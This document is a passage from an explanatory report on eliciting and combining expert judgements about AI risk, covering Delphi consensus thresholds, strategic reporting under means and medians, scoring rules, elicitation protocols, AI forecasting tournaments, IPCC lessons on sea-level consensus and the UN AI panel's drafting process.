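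The advantage of this rule is that a panel can finish without agreeing. If half the panel puts a risk near 5% and the other half near 40%, and neither half is changing its estimates, the organisers have learned what they can from further rounds. A rule that required agreement would put both halves through more rounds, and the people with the least patience or the weakest convictions would probably give in first.

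The measure misses changes that cancel out. If one member moves from 2 to 4 while another moves from 4 to 2, the counts stay the same, so organisers should also count how many members changed their answers. The 15% threshold also needs adjusting for small panels, because one person is about 17% of a panel of six.

### Policy Delphi: mapping positions

Some questions, such as whether governments should license AI developers, have no correct answer to converge on because they depend partly on values. Murray Turoff designed the policy Delphi for these questions. It is meant to set out the options, and the main arguments for and against each, before a committee or an official decides. Turoff says that consensus is not the main objective and that a sponsor may ask for a design that inhibits it.

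Panel members settle how to state the issue and which options exist, take initial positions, explain their disagreements, weigh each other's reasons and then reconsider the options. They rate each option's desirability and feasibility separately. They also rate an argument's importance separately from their confidence that it is valid, since a member may think an argument is false but still important because others believe it. Turoff's scales have no neutral point because a neutral answer reveals little in a policy debate, but members can always decline to judge.

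Turoff also recommends checking whether polarised answers follow members' affiliations. One simple index adds up the gaps between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. If company staff average 2, officials 3 and academics 5, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and the index is 6. Organisers can use a high figure to decide which items to ask more about, but it doesn't prove that anyone is protecting an interest.

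Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a policy Delphi to study European AI regulation. They invited 203 people in 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, but only 12 people took part in both. Most respondents came from universities, think tanks, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

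The second round used new questions, and members did not see the earlier results in detail. Ojanen and colleagues chose this design to bring in more perspectives, but it makes the study more like two linked surveys and means it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

Readers can easily mistake the results for predictions. While 86% of members considered it desirable to have strong instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, only 28% thought it likely. A headline that experts back global governance would be true, but readers could take it to mean that experts expect it.

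The percentages are shares of the panel, not probabilities. Some 81% of the 22 members thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. The published figure would be the same if each of those members had put the chance at 60%. In an early critique of Delphi for RAND, Sackman objected to studies that presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, and treating the panel's shares as probabilities would do the same.

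The figures also depend heavily on who took part. In the second round, 80% of members rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one of them worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have favoured formal regulation. A panel with ten company lawyers would probably have produced a lower figure from the same evidence. This matters little when the aim is to describe members' positions, provided readers know who was on the panel, but it would make a forecast unreliable.

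Officials can have a stake as well. Members rated proper funding as highly important for the national authorities and the Commission's AI Office, which enforce the EU's AI Act. Five of the second-round members were policymakers, and the researchers had recruited partly from the Commission department that contains the AI Office. But this finding did not depend on the policymakers' ratings. Of the 18 people who answered, 15 rated the funding important, so even if those 15 included all five policymakers, ten of the other 13 respondents agreed.

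### The panel of 272 experts on AI risk

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is closer to the traditional kind. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 members completed all three. Among those who named their type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and nine at frontier AI companies. Members saw charts of the group's ratings and an AI-written summary, followed by other members' full comments.

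Saeri and colleagues did not require panel members to agree on how severe the risks were. Each member spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and the study reports the averaged distributions. This was a sensible choice because members differed most over the extremes of severity. Many expected substantial harm but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and a consensus rule could have hidden that disagreement.

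The study applied a consensus threshold to its ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to equal the median. The supplement gives the second figure as 50%, so it is unclear which rule applied. Ratings that missed the threshold stayed in the results but were not marked as consensus. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

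In later rounds, the survey form was pre-filled with each member's previous answers. This saved time in a long questionnaire but made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Pre-filling reduces the pressure to conform, but an unchanged answer could mean either that a member had read the comments and was not persuaded, or that the member had clicked through to the next page.

Panel members also had a stake in the result. They chose which risks they were expert in and rated severity only for those, so someone who studies AI-enabled weapons helped rate how dangerous such weapons are. Saeri and colleagues concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, especially about their own field. Further rounds cannot correct a bias that the whole panel shares. Organisers also cannot rely on self-assessment to find the best judges, since the bankers in Brockhoff's study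 who rated their own expertise highest were not reliably the most accurate.

All the members also picked their top three concerns from the full list of risks, which gives a partial check on whether specialists exaggerated the severity of their own subject. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among those concerns but only twentieth for severity, as rated by the people who claimed expertise in it. Those specialists do not seem to have exaggerated, although concern and severity are different things.

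Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, reviewed its design and employs two of its authors. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The panel assigned the most responsibility to governments and to developers of general-purpose AI, which suits companies that buy AI from others. There is no sign that the bank steered members towards this answer, and members had good arguments for it, such as the developers' control over how models behave. But the connection is worth knowing about because other researchers already rely on the ratings. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), for example, compares them with the risks and sectors that American federal AI documents cover.

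Some AI researchers have dropped the goal of agreement. In the modified Delphi in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts discuss their first estimates and then give second ones. They don't have to match anyone else's estimates or change their own. The main drawback is the time this takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the same approach, and one model of ransomware attacks alone required each expert to give 50 estimates per round, each with reasons and a range of uncertainty.

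### How a threshold creates consensus

Delphi studies have no standard definition of consensus. The most common criterion is the percentage of members who agree, and the median threshold is 75%, according to *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*. The choice of definition can decide whether a panel counts as having reached consensus. Suppose 20 people rate a hospital's vulnerability to an AI risk from 1 to 5. One person chooses 2, six choose 3, eleven choose 4 and two choose 5.

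| Rule | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% choose 4 or 5 | 65% | No consensus |
| Ojanen and colleagues: more than 80% choose two neighbouring ratings | 85% choose 3 or 4 | High consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues, main text: 90% within one point of the median and more than 60% on it | 95% and 55% | No consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues, supplement: the same, but more than 50% on the median | 95% and 55% | Consensus |

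Counting neighbouring ratings together can group people who do not agree. In the European study, 41% of members thought severe restrictions on large AI models unlikely and another 41% were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues report this as a high consensus on "neutral to unlikely", but they print the full spread beside the label, so readers can see the split. They kept items that fell below their lowest threshold of 60% in the table and marked them "None". For example, 58% agreed with a proposal for the EU to regulate computing power and chips, so it was marked "None".

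Medical panels have handled items that fall short of consensus in different ways. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* set a threshold of 85% and published the items that failed as areas of divergence. In *From Evaluation to Implementation*, a study about adopting robotic surgery, each hospital department discussed an item until at least 70% of its members placed it in the same band of importance, and only then recorded one answer for the whole department. Every department reached the threshold, as the rules required. Asking each ministry or company for a single agreed response to an AI risk survey would have much the same effect.

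The pressure to agree can also be gentler. In the last round of *Consensus Statements Among European Sleep Surgery Experts on Tongue, Hypopharynx, and Supraglottis*, the organisers suggested that members check whether they were in the minority, and asked dissenters to give their reasons. The study acknowledges that this may have raised the level of consensus. Asking for reasons is good practice, but asking only the minority makes dissent more work than agreement.

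Uneven group sizes are also a problem because the largest group can reach the agreement threshold almost by itself. *Defining competency frameworks for undergraduate and graduate pharmacology education in Canada* addressed this by calculating agreement within each of four sectors and averaging the results. This method would work badly for a panel like the European one, where the only industry member in the second round would have received a quarter of the total weight. Organizers can avoid choosing weights by publishing each group's answers separately, if the groups are large enough to keep members anonymous.

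### Choices for the organiser

Organisers should send members the reasons behind the answers as well as the averages, and ask for reasons from people in the majority too. Members can check a reason, but an average only shows them how far they are from the others. Somebody has to summarise the reasons, and *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that the summariser's framing affects how members see each other's views. Turoff wanted at least two people in charge so that one could check the other. Organisers can also give members access to the original comments, as Saeri and colleagues did. In a large panel, they could show the averages to only a randomly chosen half of the members. If that half converges much more than the other, the averages are probably causing some of the convergence that should come from the arguments.

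The organisers should also fix the stopping rule before the first round. Three or four rounds are usually enough, and the panel should stop when answers have stopped changing, whether or not members agree. More members also drop out when there are more rounds. About a fifth of the AI risk panel did not finish, and if dissenters are the most likely to leave, a panel will appear to converge even though nobody has changed their mind. Comparing the first answers of members who left with those of members who stayed would show whether dissenters were leaving.

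Finally, organisers should publish the first-round answers beside the final ones. Only the first-round answers were given before members learned what the group thought, so comparing the two sets shows how much of the final agreement came from the process. Because some first answers rest on a misread question, organisers should ask everyone who changes an answer whether they understood the question better, saw new evidence, or deferred to the others. If most of the changes on a risk come from deference, the first-round spread is a better guide than the final spread to how uncertain the experts are.

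## Combining estimates from people with a stake in the answer

When a panel ends without agreement, its members' estimates differ, but most readers want a single number. Organisers produce one with an aggregation rule, such as a mean or a median. A member who knows the rule and cares about the result can then choose an answer for its effect on the group figure instead of stating a belief, which is called strategic reporting. It requires no allies or negotiation, and the anonymity that protects Delphi members from pressure to conform also makes it hard to identify anyone who does it.

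### How far one person can move the result

Nine experts put the probability of some harm at 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. Their mean is 15% and their median, the middle value, is 12%. Organisers can also pool the odds with a geometric mean: they convert each estimate to odds, multiply the nine odds together, take the ninth root and turn the result back into a probability. That gives 13.3%. Now suppose one expert misreports:

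| Reports | Mean | Median | Pooled odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 15% | 12% | 13.3% |
| The expert at 30% says 90% | 21.7% | 12% | 17.8% |
| The expert at 5% says 0.01% | 14.4% | 12% | 7.1% |

The mean is easier to push up than down here, because a low estimate has little room to fall. Pooled odds are most sensitive to answers near 0% or 100%. If one of the nine experts goes from 5% to 0.01%, that expert's odds are divided by about 526, and the group's odds are divided by the ninth root of 526, which is about 2. An expert who answers 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other eight answer. Organisers can set a floor on answers, and a floor of 0.1% would limit the fall in the last row to 9%. But some forecasters honestly put AI risks below 0.1%, and the floor would misstate their views.

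The median doesn't change because the expert at 30% was already above it, and a higher answer keeps them there. The expert could change the median only by answering below it, which would move it in the wrong direction. An answer of 1%, for example, would lower the median to 10%.

### What Moulin proved about medians

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that medians have a special claim to this resistance. The result needs three conditions:

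- The group is choosing one number on a line.
- Each participant has a favourite value for the group's figure and likes other values less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.
- Participants report only their favourite value.

Some rules treat all participants alike, never settle on a figure when another would suit some people better and nobody worse, and never reward a false report. Moulin proved that every such rule takes the median of the reported values together with some fixed ballots. The organisers add these ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than participants. Other papers, including *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021), call these ballots phantom voters.

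With nine experts, the organisers can add as many as eight ballots. Four at 0% and four at 100% cancel out, so the result is the ordinary median of the experts' estimates. If all eight are at 100%, the result is the highest expert estimate, which might suit a regulator who wants the worst case. Eight ballots spaced evenly between 0% and 100% would give a result of 22.2% for the nine honest estimates above, which is higher than seven of the nine experts' estimates. Organisers should therefore choose the ballots before they see any estimates, because otherwise they can choose ballots that produce the answer they want.

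The second condition is a problem for a risk panel because Moulin's participants report what they *want* the figure to be. A median gives them no reason to exaggerate that preference, but also no reason to report what they believe instead. Suppose one of the experts who believes the figure is 10% answers 30% because their institute wants a headline of 30%. The median rises from 12% to 15%. Adding two members who both answer 30% to the original panel would have the same effect, so a median also doesn't prevent a commissioner from shifting the result by packing the panel.

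The result is also limited to estimates of a single number. Moulin thought it would be hard to extend it to two dimensions, such as a risk's probability and severity. Jennings and colleagues cover several dimensions, but only where what a participant wants on one dimension doesn't depend on the outcome on another.

The main drawback of a median is that it can give too little weight to the people who know most. Suppose the experts at 25% and 30% have seen test results that the other seven have not, and the results justify an estimate of 60%. If both say 60%, the mean rises to 22.2%, but the median stays at 12%, just as it would if they were lying. The best remedy is for them to show the others the results before the final round. If a company will not allow that, the organisers can at least publish the two estimates separately and say that they rest on evidence the rest of the panel has not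 seen.

### Rewarding honest answers

Organisers can also encourage honesty by paying people according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The best known is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

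An expert who believes 10% and says so expects a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the same expert says 30%, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the exaggeration of 0.2, and the same rule holds for any belief and any size of exaggeration.

Suppose the organisers pay each of nine members $1,000 minus $1,000 times their score. An expert who believes 10% but reports 30% then loses $40 on average and raises the group's mean by 2.2 points. The expert comes out ahead if each point added to the mean is worth more than $18 to them. Exaggerating by a single point costs only ten cents on average, so even an expert with a slight interest in raising the mean gains by exaggerating a little. Both losses would be negligible to a company facing a licensing law.

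The incentive is weaker still when the outcome is far off. If the question is about 2050, the $40 loss is 24 years away and worth about $12 today at a 5% discount rate. If the question is about a catastrophe that would leave nobody to pay or collect, experts receive money only in futures where it did not happen, so the most profitable answer is 0% whatever they believe.

Some researchers ask people to predict their colleagues' answers, and organisers can check these predictions immediately. This method rewards knowledge of colleagues more than knowledge of the world, and experts don't always know what their colleagues think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computers that might have subjective experience, AI researchers and policy experts predicted on average that their group's median answer to a question about timing would be 32%, but it was 50%.

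People can also mistake such predictions for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the full report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the difference.

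Scoring also makes it possible to compare aggregation rules on questions with early answers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the median and the mean in surveys of the public and of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range forecasts. For superforecasters, the two scored almost the same, 0.1110 for the median and 0.1123 for the mean. For the public, the median did better, scoring 0.1450 against the mean's 0.1586. Using the median, which resists manipulation, therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least on questions where participants had no obvious reason to misreport.

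### Three protocols for eliciting estimates

Elicitation specialists have built these ideas into full procedures. Three of the most established are IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and Cooke's method, which differ most in how they combine many estimates into one.

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts study the questions and answer privately, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They then see everyone's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who clears up misunderstandings of the questions and gets people to examine each other's evidence. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula.

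Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future outcomes at the Great Barrier Reef, such as coral bleaching and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored the estimates once the data came in. The groups' pooled estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the discussion and second round improved both. This is good evidence that the procedure helps people who want to be right, but few participants can have had much of a stake in the outcomes, so the study doesn't show how well the procedure works with people who want a particular answer.

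SHELF also starts with private judgements and a facilitated discussion, but the experts then try to agree on one probability distribution for the group. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This wording is sensible because it invites experts to set their own positions aside, but someone with a stake can still hold out for a number they prefer. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reports that later descriptions of SHELF use an average if the experts fail to agree. This stops a single expert from blocking a result, but an expert who prefers the average to the emerging consensus can get it by refusing to agree.

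Hemming and colleagues object to treating consensus as the goal. They criticise the IPCC and the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses extinction risks, for making it policy that groups should reach consensus while giving them little advice on how to do it.

Cooke's method, or the classical model, gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. The analysts know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts answer with ranges, and the analysts check whether the truth falls inside the ranges as often as it should and how narrow the ranges are. If an expert gives 80% ranges for ten quantities, about eight of the ranges should contain the true value. Suppose three experts put a risk at 5%, 20% and 30%, and their test results give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 12%, compared with 18.3% if all three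 count equally.

Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies which found that weighting people by their performance can further improve group judgements. A recent contest between AI forecasting systems gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, while all 274 bots pooled trailed by 12.08.

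But test questions measure knowledge and judgement, not honesty on a question where the expert has a stake. A company scientist could answer every test question truthfully, earn the weight of 0.6, and skew only the estimate that affects the company. Each point the scientist added to or took off that estimate would then move the group's figure by 0.6 points instead of 0.33.

Hanea and colleagues knew of no adequately sized experiment comparing the protocols, and of none on how facilitators affect the group. IDEA seems the safer default for a panel whose members have a stake in the answer, because its discussion lets them share evidence and its private second round leaves them nobody to hold out against. This is a judgement about incentives that nobody seems to have tested.

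### An AI risk model that keeps its experts apart

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses IDEA to estimate how much AI would increase the damage from ransomware attacks on small firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

In each run of their simulation, the researchers picked one of the nine experts at random and took every input from that person, instead of merging the nine into one typical expert. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 10% chance of success and expects $1 million in damage if it works, while another says 50% and $10 million. Their expected losses are $0.1 million and $5 million, which average $2.55 million. Averaging the inputs first would give a 30% chance of $5.5 million in damage, or an expected loss of $1.65 million. This is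 lower because averaging the inputs loses the fact that the same person gave both high numbers. Keeping the experts separate also leaves their disagreement visible in the final range.

The average loss counts all nine experts equally, so, like any mean, it rises if one expert inflates a damage estimate. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and these unbounded quantities leave the most room to exaggerate.

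The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An organiser could use a low correlation to decide whom to ask for more explanation, but it would be unfair to treat it as a sign that the expert was answering strategically, because odd answers often have more ordinary causes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

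An expert simulated by a language model has no employer to please, but the company that trained the model still has a stake in the answer. In the same study, five simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. They also disagreed less with each other than the human experts did, which a reader could easily mistake for greater certainty. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the estimators come from the same kind of system whose risks they are estimating.

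### Disagreement that outlasts the argument

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A compromise at the midpoint, about 5.5%, would also have been far too low, because averaging cannot correct an error that both groups share.

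On the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the median of everyone's forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. However, people's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. This is a problem for applying Cooke's method to AI catastrophes, since both the worried and the unworried included good short-range forecasters. The groups also disagree on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

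The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. It reports that the "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the "skeptical" group's estimate of 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

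Forecasters sometimes converge when they get new evidence. A laboratory trial in 2025 tested whether language models helped novices with tasks involved in making a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to the models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, so a minority with deep knowledge of a field doesn't necessarily have the best evidence. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. Their estimates also moved closer together, though some of this convergence may be conformity, because they had seen each other's forecasts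 as well as the trial result.

LEAP's newest published risk forecasts, from May and June 2026, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts in the earlier exercises, but here they gave the higher figure, for a much smaller kind of disaster.

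The panel also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about the speed of progress. If two experts accept those figures and think only those two scenarios are possible, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%. They still agree about how dangerous each kind of progress would be. Conditional questions separate the two issues, and evidence about the speed of AI progress will arrive much sooner than evidence about catastrophe.

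A published median doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or whether each of them is unsure. More discussion and shared evidence may reduce the disagreement, but reducing each expert's own uncertainty probably requires new research.

Even when the estimates are settled, people can still dispute how to describe them. In February 2026 the institute summarised a LEAP survey about when AI would outdo superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views and that the full report gave a different picture. The company may be right, but it works with superforecasters and argues publicly that AI should supplement rather than replace them.

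Lasting disagreement is a failure if the members have misread the question, use different definitions or have not seen each other's evidence, because more work would fix these problems. If they have done that work and still differ, forcing them to agree on one figure would throw information away. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that when risk models built on different assumptions diverge, the gap shows which assumptions matter most.

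Disagreement is weak evidence that nobody bargained. It suggests that the experts didn't trade their way to a common number, but two camps of lobbyists would also finish far apart, and each might have exaggerated to offset the other. Asking experts for cruxes, the findings that would change their estimates, helps to tell these cases apart. If an expert says that a particular trial result would halve their estimate, the panel can later check whether it does. An expert who can't name any such result may simply be very sure, but the organisers have good reason to ask what the estimate rests on. Panels that question the same people repeatedly can see whether their estimates move when the evidence arrives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this among the advantages of LEAP's design.

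## Writing a joint text when the authors disagree

Organisers can calculate a median without asking anyone to accept it, but most of an assessment is prose, which its authors must be willing to sign. Even when no government or company takes part, authors who want a text they can all sign may leave out things that some of them believe.

### What the IPCC left out of its 2007 sea-level figure

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by several metres, and much of it rests on rock below sea level, where warming water can reach it. In 2001, IPCC authors reported wide agreement that the ice sheet was very unlikely to add substantially to sea level this century. A year later the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating platform further north in Antarctica, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this behaviour.

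In their 2007 report, IPCC authors projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. They assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. The summary explained that the published literature offered no basis for modelling faster flow, but that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in step with temperature. The authors could not exclude larger values, but said they understood the process too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

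O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why the earlier consensus had collapsed. They attribute the collapse partly to new evidence, but also to how the IPCC selected its authors and how the writing groups worked together. A single chapter covered both past and future sea level in 2001, but in 2007 the IPCC split observations of ice, observations of sea level and projections among three chapters with separate teams.

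Whether this was drift is debatable. The new observations had undermined the old models, and a scientist writing alone might also have declined to give a number. There is no sign that any author wanted a low figure. But the authors wanted a text their colleagues would accept and they could defend from published work, which made it easier to omit the disputed part than to estimate it roughly.

A rough estimate was possible, and Vaughan and Spouge (2002) had already obtained one from a panel of experts in *Risk estimation of collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet*. The panel thought a collapse within the next few centuries unlikely, but its answers implied a 5% chance that, within 200 years, the ice sheet would be raising seas by at least 10 mm a year, or a metre a century. This estimate was only opinion, but it was more useful to someone planning a sea wall than no figure.

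The IPCC stated beside the figures that they excluded faster ice flow, but people often quoted them without this caveat, and many readers took 59 cm as the worst case. A footnote explained that the 2001 ranges would have been similar if uncertainty had been treated in the same way, but because the top of the 2001 range had been 88 cm, it looked as if scientists had become less worried. Oppenheimer and colleagues warned in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers focus on the numbers a panel agrees on and lose sight of the uncertainties it has set aside.

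Those uncertainties were large. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used Cooke's method, which weights experts by their test results. The experts' median estimate was that ice sheets alone would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm.

### Why agreement can favour the lower figure

Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson (2019) explain how this can happen in *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. If most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10 but a few think it could reach 100, everyone can accept 1 to 10, so the group reports that range as its consensus.

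The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose five authors estimate the chance of some harm at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, and want to write that the chance is "at least" some figure. Each will accept any figure up to their own estimate.

| Authors who must accept the sentence | Strongest sentence they can write |
|---|---|
| All five | "at least 2%" |
| Four of the five | "at least 5%" |
| Three of the five | "at least 10%" |

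If all five authors must agree on a lower limit, the least worried author sets it at 2%, without threatening anyone or even arguing. The most worried author likewise sets the upper limit at 40%. Authors who print both limits give readers a wide range that reflects their views fairly. If they print only "at least 2%", readers cannot tell that one author's estimate is 20 times higher.

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue more broadly in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", meaning that their wrong predictions are more often too mild than too alarming. One of the studies they discuss found that seas rose by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the best estimate in the IPCC's 2001 projections was below 2 mm a year. They suggest that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion make researchers more wary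 of overstating a danger than of understating it.

The evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a general rule. Brysse and colleagues discuss selected cases and acknowledge that IPCC authors have sometimes overpredicted too. The ice-sheet study's three authors also worked on the Brysse paper, which uses the ice sheet as one of its main examples, so the two papers don't independently support each other. A prediction can also be too low because a model lacks some process, even when the modelers are bold.

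There are also counterexamples. The IPCC claimed in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, then withdrew the claim in 2010 as unfounded. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual causes of warming, such as emissions.

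We can't assume that AI assessments also understate risk, so correcting for it would be a mistake. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work on viruses. In both cases they gave their own estimates and didn't have to agree on a joint text. AI researchers may also gain attention or funding from an alarming finding, which would weaken or reverse the pressure that Brysse and colleagues describe.

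### What confidence language can preserve

The IPCC expresses uncertainty in a joint text mainly through a fixed vocabulary, which Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note for authors. One scale defines likelihood terms as probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The other rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence and how much the experts agree.

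The two scales measure different things. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who says 50% about an AI catastrophe because they have no idea should have very low confidence in the figure. If both write only "50%", readers can't tell how confident each of them is.

But the vocabulary can also hide disagreement. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so an author who puts the probability at 70% and one who puts it at 99% can both accept it. Changing "very likely" to "likely" is only one step down the scale, but it raises the largest permitted chance of being wrong from 10% to 34%. "Medium confidence" can describe modest evidence that everyone reads the same way, or strong evidence that they interpret differently. Authors can prevent this ambiguity by stating the evidence and the agreement separately,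 as the guidance allows.

Readers also misunderstand the terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that people took IPCC phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They recommend printing the numerical probabilities beside the words.

Stating confidence levels worked well in the IPCC's 2021 report, where it let authors who doubted a high estimate of sea-level rise sign the report without removing that estimate. For very high emissions, the report gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because ice sheets are so poorly understood. The 2007 report had also said that larger values could not be excluded, but it gave no figure.

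### How the UN's AI panel wrote its first report

The UN's scientific panel on AI also had to produce a joint text, and no government approved its wording. Its 40 members, appointed in February 2026, first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half.

Her fellow co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, described the process at the General Assembly's June briefing, according to a machine transcript by UN Transcripts. Members ranked seven working groups by how much they could contribute to each. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly.

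In April the members met in Madrid and created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions and keep the chapters consistent. The group met every week, and any member could attend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports in its end matter more than 60 virtual meetings and three days of meetings in person.

This openness made it harder for a few people to settle a disputed passage without the others knowing. But it did not give everyone equal influence, because most members had two or three meetings a week and those with the most time could attend more of them. A member who missed a meeting could still read the drafts.

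In Madrid, the members also discussed what to do if someone disagreed with a conclusion so strongly that they might hold up the report. They decided that each member would read the full text at the end and give a "go" or "no-go". No member could block publication, but the panel would print any disagreement at the end of the report. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had used this option and that the members had "managed to negotiate".

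The word "negotiate" is weak evidence that members bargained. Bengio made the remark in passing, and the software that transcribed it got his name wrong, so the wording may be wrong too. Even if it is right, he may have meant only that members talked until they found sentences they believed. Bargaining would mean, for example, that a member dropped an objection to the cybersecurity findings in return for a change to the findings on jobs. There is no public evidence that this happened.

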